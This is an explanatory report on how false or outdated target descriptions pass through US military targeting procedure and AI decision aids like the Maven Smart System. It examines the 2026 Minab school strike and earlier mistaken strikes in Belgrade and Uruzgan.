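# False descriptions of targets as a failure of military AI decision support

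## How a target description reaches an AI decision aid

A military decision aid is software that gathers, ranks or summarizes information, or recommends actions, for a person who then decides. Decision support programs date from the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees (Wood, Robbins et al., *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Newer ones learn from data to pick out vehicles in drone video, sift intercepted messages and draft briefings. The Pentagon's flagship is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. An official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

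All of these decision aids sort and rank using descriptions that a person or another program has already recorded, for example that a building is a barracks or that a man is a fighter. Upstream mischaracterization is a false description of a person, place or situation that enters before the aid processes it. The aid then produces a wrong result even though its processing is sound, so an engineer who inspected the software afterwards would find no fault to repair.

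Software can also introduce errors when its input is true. An image classifier may mistake a water tank for a missile launcher, and a language model may add a fact to its summary that appears in none of the source documents. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler case, in which a model that learned to spot flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Investigators can distinguish these errors from input errors, at least in hindsight, by correcting the input and running the same software again. If the output is now right, the original input was at fault.

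Whether an error is internal or upstream depends on which piece of software is being considered. Maven can take in detections from an outside AI system and pass them to a language-model assistant for questions and analysis, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If the outside system mislabels a truck, the error is internal to that system and upstream of the assistant.

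Policy writing tends to focus on the workings of the AI system itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that corrupt or outdated data can pass straight into decisions on the use of force. But their list of technical failures covers only enemy tampering (some of it upstream, such as fake sensor data) and systems that pursue the wrong objective. It omits records that are merely out of date.

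### Five kinds of false description

| Kind | Where the falsehood lies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of date | The description used to be true | A record lists a barracks, but the soldiers left three years ago and a clinic moved in. |
| Wrong identity | True facts sit on the wrong person or place | An analyst attaches a militia commander's file to a shopkeeper with the same name. |
| Misread behavior | Somebody saw a real act and mistook its meaning | A drone crew reports men burying a roadside bomb, but the men are mending a water pipe. |
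| Wrong location | The target exists, but somewhere else | The entry for a real rocket store carries the coordinates of the bakery across the road. |
| Deliberately fabricated | Somebody lied | An informant invents a weapons cache in the house of a man he owes money. |

These kinds of error can combine, and they call for different checks. Press reports blame an out-of-date record for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Such a record may come from an honest and competent source, so only checking the place again, rather than the source, will expose the error. When the location is wrong, every report about the rocket store may be accurate and recent, with the error confined to a few digits of its coordinates. A fabricated report can be recent, detailed and consistent with everything else on file, because the person who made it up may have intended it to be.

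### From first report to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) gives a detailed public account of the American procedure. Aftergood (2016) reported on the 230-page manual in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* when it came to light that November. The Joint Chiefs later aligned the discussion of target development in the military's general targeting handbook, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), with the manual. The manual is now a decade old and lets commands tailor parts of the process, so practice in 2026 may differ in detail. The example below follows one invented record through the process the manual describes.

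The first report comes from whoever has some contact with the place, such as a patrol, an informant or a drone crew. Suppose a patrol reports one night that soldiers sleep in a two-story block beside a road. The report is correct, but a month later the soldiers leave and a clinic moves in. The patrol can describe the block in its own words and include any doubts. People who handle the report later will know no more about that night than the patrol wrote down.

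An analyst then turns the report into an entry with fixed fields, including a name, coordinates and a five-digit category code for the building's function. No one has more influence over the description than this analyst, because many later steps work from the code. The code cannot record the patrol's doubts, although a written remark can.

The entry goes into the target database, which the manual identifies as the Modernized Integrated Database. Many users can create records in some parts of it, but in the controlled part only an account with the right "responsible producer" code can create, update or delete a record. Other users must send that producer a change request. This keeps careless edits out, but it also means that an officer who drives past and sees nurses at the door may only be able to request a correction.

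Any command, service or agency may now nominate the block for development as a target. An independent reviewer checks whether the file meets the standards for content and documentation. If it doesn't, the reviewer sends it back with comments rather than rewriting it. A complete file can pass this review even if its description of the block is out of date.

A no-strike list is a register of protected places, but it can omit a clinic that the target database codes as a barracks. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a command can start a no-strike list by querying that same database for a core set of category codes, such as 43420 for medical clinics or 49610 for primary and secondary schools. The block carries a barracks code, so the query does not return it. Staff must also compare the no-strike list with the target lists whenever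 one of them changes, but this only finds places that are on both, and the block is only on a target list. The clinic could still be caught in two other ways, though both depend on somebody knowing about it. The Defense Intelligence Agency looks for wrongly assigned codes, and bodies outside the Defense Department can report protected sites, which a command may list before anyone has confirmed them.

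Vetting comes next, and it is the one step whose whole purpose is to ask whether the description is accurate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have four agencies vote as standard: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps. They consider nine elements of the file, including location, function and sourcing. Each agency has four possible votes:

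- concur
- concur with comments
- nonconcur, with reasons
- abstain, if it has no expertise or no intelligence of its own on the target

Voters can object to a description, but they may not change the target intelligence during the session, so any correction has to be made elsewhere. Since each agency votes within its own discipline, a building known from a single patrol report could collect several abstentions, which would mean only that those agencies have nothing to check the description against. Agencies normally have ten working days to vet a batch of about twenty candidates, or 48 hours for an expedited request. Commanders may skip vetting, though the manual advises against it.

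Legal review happens in the next step, validation. Once a building has been identified as a barracks, for example, validation considers whether forces may attack it and whether doing so would serve the commander's aims. A legal adviser checks the target as described against the law of war and the rules of engagement, then makes a recommendation to the validating officer, who can refuse the target or restrict how forces may attack it. Both work largely from the description they are given, although the law also requires an attacker to verify what it attacks.

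Once valid, the block joins a target list. Subordinate commands pick from the list, a board combines and ranks their choices, and the commander approves the result. Before a strike, staff also estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's no-strike instruction, the imagery for this estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. An analyst examines the imagery to find protected places around the target, and the 2015 revision reworded the procedure to reflect that identifying the target is not primarily this analyst's job. A footnote adds that the 90-day rule sets no standard for refreshing database records.

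Each joint force limits how old the intelligence supporting a target may be, and a target whose intelligence is older than that comes off the list until it has been vetted and validated again. The protection this gives depends on the limit the force chooses. Within the limit, a target should go back to vetting only if somebody has observed a significant change in its function, so a building that has become a clinic without anyone noticing would not be sent back.

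The crew that carries out the strike receives a location to hit. It may break off if it sees something wrong, but it cannot amend the target's file, which only a few people can edit. Under the no-strike instruction, everyone in the chain, from observers to weapons operators, still has an inherent responsibility for positive identification, meaning the required degree of certainty that the object of attack is a lawful target.

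### What the Maven Smart System adds

A decision aid shows records like this one alongside many other kinds of data. Maven's first contribution is data fusion, which brings many sources into one display. At US Central Command in 2024, it showed data from 179 sources on a single map, according to a count cited by CSIS. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the program, recalls that staff used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Fusion can help users catch a false record, but only if a sensor has observed the site. For example, a user who sees the barracks entry next to live video of a waiting room may notice the error.

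The second function is image labeling. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone pictures for objects of interest and draw a yellow box around each, and a human analyst is supposed to confirm the label. The next function is ranking. In public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Decision aids can also rank the targets themselves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a system that gives analysts a prioritized target list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to civilians for each entry. In both cases, the software uses the description of the target without checking it.

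Together these functions save a lot of labor. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best-regarded targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. In the war with Iran, the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Harper reports an official figure of 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That pace is less alarming than a comparison with vetting batches of twenty suggests, because staff can vet a target long before a war begins. However, when they vet a target early, its record has more time to become outdated.

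CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality." Its figures cover speed and staffing, and none measure how often the underlying descriptions were right. Meanwhile, access to Maven keeps growing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps expanded its licensing on October 1.

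### Context and retrieval

Maven also includes language models, which read and write text. One tool, Maven Threads, lets users analyze documents they upload. Another, Maven Agent Studio, offers assistants that can access an organization's own information. Anthropic's model Claude powered these functions when CSIS described them. By then, however, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic was fighting the designation in court.

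Any model answers from its context, which is all the text it receives for that answer: standing instructions, any documents and the user's question. Training gives a model general knowledge, such as what a barracks is, but not who sleeps in a certain block this week. Many systems use retrieval to supply such current information. A search program compares the question with a store of documents and copies the best-matching passages into the context, and the model then writes its answer.

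Suppose an officer asks what stands at a certain grid reference. The search finds the barracks entry because the grid reference matches, and the model reports a barracks. Every part of the system has worked as intended, but the search selects entries by relevance, and a false entry about the block is as relevant to the question as a true one. If nobody has filed a report about the clinic, the search cannot find one.

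### The same answer from a true record and a false one

Two blocks, North and South, could have identical entries (barracks, active, 60 occupants) even though North houses soldiers and South is a clinic. An officer asks for strike options on each. For both blocks, one available aircraft is 90 kilometers away and flies at 900 kilometers an hour, and another is 200 kilometers away and flies at 800. The aid calculates flight times of 6 and 15 minutes and ranks the first aircraft higher. This arithmetic is correct for both blocks. If the aid also estimates civilian deaths inside the building, it gives zero for both, because it counts all 60 occupants as soldiers.

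The aid computes its output from the record alone. If North and South have the same record, they get the same output, even if the actual conditions differ greatly. A confidence score does not help if the software also derives it from the record, and repeating the calculation by hand shows only that the software calculated correctly. To tell the clinic from the barracks, the officer needs information about the actual site that does not come from the record, such as a photograph of the front door taken this week or a report from a resident of the town.

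## The 2026 Minab school strike: an outdated record acted on at speed

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on the morning of February 28, 2026. A strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, an hour later, according to the provincial governor's account in *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry said that American forces were attacking the base, which had once included the school building. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

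The case resembles the invented example of a clinic that took over a barracks, except that an American analyst had noticed the change at Minab and recorded it about seven years before the strike.

### What the Pentagon has confirmed

The Pentagon has confirmed very little. It said in March that it was investigating. At a press conference on March 4, it showed a map of American strikes that had a red diamond at Minab's location but did not name the city, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role, citing the pending investigation. President Trump at first blamed Iran and was still saying four months later, "I don't think it was us," according to AP.

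Anyone can check the satellite images, videos and archived school website, which are public. What happened inside the military is known almost entirely from officials who spoke anonymously. Several news organizations have published such accounts, including *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026), and the accounts agree on the main points. Some of the outlets may have spoken to the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The letters from Congress also add less evidence than they seem to. In a letter of July 13, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) listed the apparent failures, but they took the list from press reports.

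The formal inquiry was assigned to a general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that, according to lawmakers, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. Anonymous sources told CNN that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. They called the omission unprecedented for such a high-profile strike. A US official replied that the Pentagon intended the inquiry to replace that stage and wanted to keep it separate from agencies that might have had a role in the strike. That concern is reasonable, because the DIA would have been reviewing a mistake made with its own data.

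In June, senators tried to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon released its report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). On October 15, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold the report back until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, after the elections, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By comparison, AP notes that the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

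### How many people died

Counts of the dead differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out. One figure in the table comes from the rights group Femena's introduction to Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026), an Iranian journalist's report that Femena republished. The UN mission's figure comes secondhand from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

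| Origin of the figure | Total dead | Children or students | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | 157 to 168 | 123 of the 157 people it named | AP |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | not given | EconoTimes |
| Femena | 168 | 110 students | Femena's introduction to Mohammadi |
| Iranian Red Crescent | 175 | not given | Reuters |
| Iran's UN ambassador in Geneva | not given | 150 students | Reuters |
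| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 children | Cohen |
| 25 senators, from press reports | at least 175 | about 120 children | U.S. Senate |

The number 168 appears both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed. AP, too, gives it as the total that state media reported in the first days. Someone probably mistook one for the other. The Airwars count is the best supported, since the group spent months matching the dead to names. All 123 children it identified were 13 or younger, and 26 of the 34 adults worked at the school.

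### The old label and the newer pictures

The missile appears to have gone where its operators sent it, which means the mistake lay in what the planners believed was there. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the IRGC compound were the only places hit within five kilometers between February 28 and March 2, with the explosions spread along a line of about 325 meters. That pattern suggests that planners selected the buildings individually. Four of the five munitions experts Reuters consulted said the missile in a video of the attack was probably an American Tomahawk, which flies to preset coordinates.

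That belief seems to have come from an old entry. CNN reported on July 7 that the records for several targets, including the IRGC facility next to the school, held information more than ten years old. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) gives a full summary of the CNN report, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a shorter one. These summaries and the satellite pictures give a rough chronology.

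| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The future school and the base share one compound. | Satellite image, in The New Arab |
| Mid-2015 | A wall separates the building from the base. | Satellite image, in Reuters |
| 2016 | The school has its own entrance. | Satellite image, in Harici |
| 2018 | Painted murals are visible on the outer walls. | Satellite image, in Reuters |
| 2019 | An American analyst notes that the site seems to have become a school. | Press reports, in the U.S. Senate letter; an anonymous official, in AP |
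| Later years | Staff review the site several times, but nobody updates the target database. | Press reports, in the U.S. Senate letter |
| December 2025 | People gather in the schoolyard. | Satellite image, in Reuters |
| Before the strike | Commanders bypass warnings that the data are old. | Anonymous officials, in Cohen |

An entry made in 2013 could have been accurate at the time, which would make Minab a clear case of a description that went out of date. Accounts differ on what the entry covered. Some describe a record for the school building, still classed as a naval facility. Others describe a record for the whole IRGC facility, and planners would have chosen individual buildings to hit within it. If there was only one record for the compound, its description may still have been partly true, and the mistake was to assume that the compound's old boundary still held. Reuters could not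 confirm whether the IRGC was still using the base.

The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the wall and the murals. Newer pictures would have helped, but somebody also needed to look at the old ones and question the label, which is easier in hindsight. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) calls the changes in the imagery "subtle" and argues that reviewers who did not compare new pictures with old ones had little reason for doubt.

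The Joint Chiefs' 90-day limit on imagery may not have applied to these pictures, since it covers only the estimate of harm to nearby civilians. It is not publicly known whether staff made such an estimate for Minab with recent pictures, or what they saw in them.

Evidence that the building was a school was also on the open internet. The school's website had dozens of photographs of pupils in class and at play, including girls in identical pink and white. A local business listing showed a sign marked "Girls School" in the alley outside. The school's website gave the address as "Resalat Blvd, Alley No. 9, behind Asef Brigade." The news site IranWire describes the Asef Brigade as a missile unit under the IRGC navy, so a reader looking for military sites could have taken the address as confirmation of the old label. The school belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with the IRGC, and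 its pupils included children of Guard officers as well as children from local families. These links to the IRGC did not make the building a military target, but they may have made the site harder to interpret from fragments of information.

### The analyst's note

The anonymous US official who spoke to AP said that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that word did not spread widely enough among the different staffs and agencies. According to press reports cited in the senators' letter, the people who developed the target did not know because the analyst had entered the information in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database.

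It is unclear how strong the analyst's remark was. In a July 24 letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026) refers to an intelligence warning that the school should be removed from the target list, and asks why it was still there years later. Press accounts describe a weaker remark, a note that the site appeared to have changed, which would not oblige anyone to act. No public account establishes whether the analyst also sent a change request to the office responsible for the record. Kaine also asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns, which suggests that even a senator could not tell.

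The later reviews are harder to explain. Staff reportedly looked at the site several more times, and Kaine writes that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target." A reviewer who mainly rereads the file will keep approving an outdated entry, because everything in the file is consistent with it. But CNN's sources say that the databases still marked the intelligence as badly out of date in 2026. The reviews may have taken place in another system, or they may have checked the file's paperwork without adding any new observation. The unpublished report should be able to settle this.

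### MIDB, MARS and the stores that were never connected

The official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The DIA oversees both the MIDB and its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which uses AI and more automation. The move to MARS is years behind schedule. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020.

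A database that relies on manual entry stays current only if people update it record by record. If an analyst sees a new wall in a picture and describes it in one program, the record in MIDB stays the same until somebody enters the change there too. According to the same report, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, so information in them reaches it only if somebody copies it across. Analysts have many sites to watch, and after writing a note in an official tool, they may reasonably assume that the right people will see it.

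The Minab record does not seem to have been unusually old. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the flaws and the delay to MARS, a spokesperson did not address them directly but referred to the thorough work of the assigned analysts.

A link between the databases would have helped only if it had attached the note to the right entry and somebody had then decided which of the two descriptions was correct. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, doubts that the military has enough people for this kind of work. He described targeting as a moribund career field that withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled that as early as 2017 he could barely fill its posts. Even so, he thinks nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

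### Warnings bypassed for "expediency"

According to CNN's three anonymous sources, both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. A senior officer had to approve each target before it could join a strike list. Senior commanders approved targets despite the warnings. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

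Analysts were trying to update thousands of records in that period and could not finish. They began with moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to American forces, and left fixed facilities for later. This order makes sense if the main worry is location, because a missile launcher can move within hours. But it works badly for changes of use, because a fixed building can become a school, and such a change becomes more likely the longer its record goes without review.

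Accounts differ on how much time the staff had. Bloomberg reported on September 18 that Trump had asked for an overwhelming aerial assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. The 25 senators object that the administration spent weeks planning a war it had chosen to start.

Commanders may also have found the warnings easy to discount. An old record can still be correct, and if many of the Iranian records carried a notice about their age, the notice was no reason to stop at Minab in particular. The analyst's note was about that building specifically, but it was in the other tool. An officer who had seen "this entry is ten years old" and "this looks like a school" side by side would have had a specific reason to hold back the strike.

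Vetting is optional, but reviewers could have raised the problem again at that stage. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included formal vetting.

None of these claims about the warnings has been officially confirmed. A White House official responded to CNN's report by saying that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians. Central Command declined to comment. The US official who later spoke to CNN, also anonymously, described failures that "went back years" and involved many possible missteps. That account is compatible with the claims about bypassed warnings, but it spreads the blame well beyond the commanders who approved the list.

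### Fewer people to check for civilians

Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by 90 percent, according to Michigan Public (2026). The teams worked with commanders on target planning and helped make sure that targets were military. They also helped compile no-strike lists and could suggest smaller weapons. CNN's sources said that a staff of ten specialists at Central Command had shrunk to one full-time employee before the war.

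Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024 as a branch chief, told AP that the cuts stopped the center's work on updating no-strike lists, and that it was well known during his time there that the list was out of date. This makes the effect of the cuts harder to judge, because the list was already in poor condition and the false entry was years older than the cuts. But shortly before Central Command approved targets at a far higher rate than usual, the cuts removed a group of people whose job was to look for this kind of mistake.

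Like the invented clinic, the school would probably have been missing from any no-strike list that staff built by querying the target database. Civilian-protection staff could have added it from other sources, such as the business listing, but it is impossible to say whether they would have checked Minab in time. An anonymous former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality, but offered no evidence about this target.

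### The dispute over AI's part

People suspected AI within days of the strike, partly because the Pentagon and Anthropic, Claude's maker, had just argued publicly over military use of AI. The first officials to talk, cited by the New York Times in March, blamed human error rather than new technology, as did the sources Albergotti cited in Semafor a week later.

Albergotti argues from how the military normally handles such a target. A fixed base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen long in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures and kept on a list that Central Command had built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. In the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, human reviewers would have rechecked the target and, if something seemed odd, could have asked for computer-vision software to compare images over time. Much of this account describes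 what would usually happen, and military experts told Albergotti that it was unclear whether anybody had requested the image comparison for Minab.

He also suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software can compare far more images than a person can and even an internet search would have found the school. That may be true of a system set up to make those checks, but it does not follow for one that plans strikes from existing target records.

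Bloomberg reported in September that investigators had found overreliance on AI, gaps in the information about the site and the loss of civilian-protection staff. Its sources described a "cascade of preventable failures." Some staff had expected Maven to flag the outdated record. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. These accounts also come from anonymous officials, but they appeared months after the inquiry's first version, whereas the March denials came before it.

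Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company and Bloomberg's sources could both be right. If Maven received an entry that listed the building as part of a naval base, it processed false data correctly when it recommended the building, and it should not have done so if the entry had been corrected. Software can work as designed while its users wrongly believe that it also checks the age of its data. In that case, officers' training and the information the system displays need fixing as much as the code does. Much depends on whether Maven's screens showed the age warnings from MIDB and MARS, which is not publicly known.

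Albergotti offers the belief that AI could have caught the mistake as a reason to trust the technology. That belief may have been part of the problem, because it would have given an officer in February 2026 a reason not to open the file.

Maven's broader role in the war is better documented. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a Palantir conference on March 12 that American forces used it to fuse data, match units to targets and generate plans of attack. Matching and planning both start from a target that somebody has already accepted.

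Some commentators think asking whether AI made the mistake is too narrow. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that it amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make military and legal judgments. An article in Lawfare blames the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process" for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. The two positions are largely compatible. A process that allows ten-year-old records causes some mistaken strikes at any speed, and software that lets a small staff prepare many more strikes a day will cause more of them unless checking increases at the same rate. The Minab strike is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a planner working by hand could have taken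 the same coordinates from the same entry.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though AI had helped with targeting. This was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. Nobody has reported that Maven launched a strike by itself, and every account so far is consistent with human approval. But approval alone would not show how closely the officer looked at the record, or whether a recommendation on the screen made a closer look seem unnecessary.

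Less is known about the language model than about the rest of the case. Maven reportedly included Claude at the time. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarized relevant documents and passed the results to Maven, which could itself suggest targets and help rank them. The Decoder may be attributing the whole system's work to Claude. Neither account connects Claude to the Minab record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). To find out, investigators would need logs of which documents Claude received about the compound, what it wrote,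 and who read its answer before approving the target.

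## How earlier strikes came to rest on false descriptions

The record behind the Minab strike was probably accurate when it was first written, but other descriptions are false from the start. Five earlier American strikes show several ways this can happen. Official inquiries or independent researchers have reconstructed those strikes in more detail than is yet public about Minab. In each case, people rather than software made the decisive mistake.

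| Strike | What the attackers believed | What was there | Kind of error | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, May 7, 1999 | A Yugoslav military supply headquarters | The Chinese embassy | Wrong location | 3 |
| Uruzgan, February 21, 2010 | Taliban fighters moving against American troops | Civilians in three vehicles | Misread behavior | Up to 23 |
| Takhar, September 2, 2010 | A Taliban deputy governor using an alias | A former commander working on an election campaign | Wrong identity | 10 |
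| Kunduz, October 3, 2015 | A government compound that the Taliban had seized | A hospital | Wrong location | 30 to 42 |
| Kabul, August 29, 2021 | A militant preparing a car bomb | An aid worker and his family | Misread behavior | 10 |

The Takhar row gives the finding of Clark (2011), in *The Takhar attack*, which the American military rejects.

### Belgrade: from a street address to coordinates

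In the spring of 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, American intelligence officers proposed a new target, the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. They knew its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but an air attack needs coordinates. That July, CIA director George Tenet told a House committee how his agency had worked them out (CIA, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

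An officer consulted three maps, printed in 1989, 1996 and 1997, and none of them showed the directorate. The officer then estimated its position by "intersection" and "resection," in which soldiers draw lines of bearing to or from known points and mark where they cross. The methods are accurate enough for general navigation, but Tenet said nobody should use them for aerial targeting because they give only an approximate position. The officer's estimate fell on the Chinese embassy, about 300 meters from the directorate's real headquarters.

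Several checks should have caught the mistake. A database search for protected places near the coordinates found nothing because the Chinese embassy was still listed at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Satellite pictures of the building showed no flag or seal. The CIA reviewed the proposal at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located the building. According to Tenet, the mistake came to be treated as fact.

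Reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff received a file with no caution about the location and assumed the location was right. They compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with a database, but an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered this target's information into that database, so the comparison was circular. It could have exposed a typing error, but the two entries would have matched regardless of what stood on the site.

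American officials had visited the embassy at its new address, and some CIA employees knew where it was. A 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but only in passing, and nobody copied it into the databases. Much the same happened to the analyst's note about the Minab school. Tenet argued that nobody assembling a file on a supply headquarters would reasonably have asked where the Chinese embassy was. That is a fair defense of the officer who worked with the maps, but a weaker one of the search for protected places, which was meant to check for sites such as embassies.

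He also explained, 27 years before Minab, why the entry was wrong. Analysts build these databases to catalog targets, so places that aren't targets, such as embassies, get little attention. But a search for protected places depends entirely on those entries. Tenet added that managers often cut database upkeep first when resources are tight, and that staff see the work as "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated."

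One intelligence officer doubted the target after coming across the proposal by chance and remembering that the directorate stood a block away from the marked building. On May 4, three days before the bombing, the officer telephoned the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening found information that supported the suspicion. But the officer did not know that the building was already on the target list, and left for a training course without passing the new information on. Back at work on May 7, the officer learned that the strike was due that night and called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way.

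People remember that last call differently. Staff in Europe say they understood that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. The officer could tell them that the label was doubtful but not what the building was, and they assumed something close to what they already believed.

Tenet was defending his agency, and China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. But most of what he disclosed embarrassed the CIA, including that it had never before put together a complete target proposal on its own. His account also explains the error without assuming that anyone knew about the embassy. He announced some general remedies: rapid procedures for critical database updates, stronger procedures for selecting and validating targets, and a higher priority for keeping databases current. Only these would apply to a school or a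 clinic, because the other remedies were specific to foreign governments' buildings. Agencies would report whenever an embassy moved, and in future wars the United States would ask other governments where their facilities were.

### Uruzgan: what the drone crew passed on

In February 2010, American special forces and Afghan soldiers were tracking insurgents in Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan. A Predator drone, flown by a crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, spotted three vehicles on a main road about seven miles from the troops, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*. The special forces believed the convoy was a Taliban force trying to outflank them, but the vehicles were carrying 30 civilians. Helicopters fired on the convoy, and U.S. Forces-Afghanistan (2010) reported up to 23 killed and 12 injured.

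The ground commander who ordered the strike depended on other people's accounts of the convoy. Image analysts in Florida watched the drone's video and typed what they saw into a chat channel. The drone's crew in Nevada read those messages, watched the same video and spoke to the ground force by radio. A description of the passengers could therefore change twice before it reached the commander.

The cockpit transcript, which the Los Angeles Times obtained and published in 2011, shows this happening. When the analysts reported a child, members of the crew doubted it, and one complained that the analysts were quicker to call out children than rifles. In later exchanges the children were described as adolescents or teenagers. The crew counted the adults as "military-aged males," a label that fits almost any man, whatever he is doing. When the travelers stopped at dawn to pray, the crew took it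 as a sign that they were Taliban, although Afghan civilians commonly pray at dawn too.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the attack for the Army, found that someone had seen two children among the vehicles beforehand, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. He concluded that the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that this was not an attacking force. The crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional," according to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*.

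As well as the crew, McHale blamed flawed analysis by American commanders and poorly functioning command posts that failed to give the ground commander the evidence he needed. One piece of contrary evidence did not depend on the crew's interpretation. The convoy was seven miles away, which is a long way for a force that is supposed to be closing in. The ground commander seems to have taken this into account for a while. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a timeline built from McHale's file, shows that shortly after 5:30 a.m. a gunship overhead was running out of fuel and could stay only five more minutes without a mission. The commander decided that the convoy was still too far away and that he would let things unfold.

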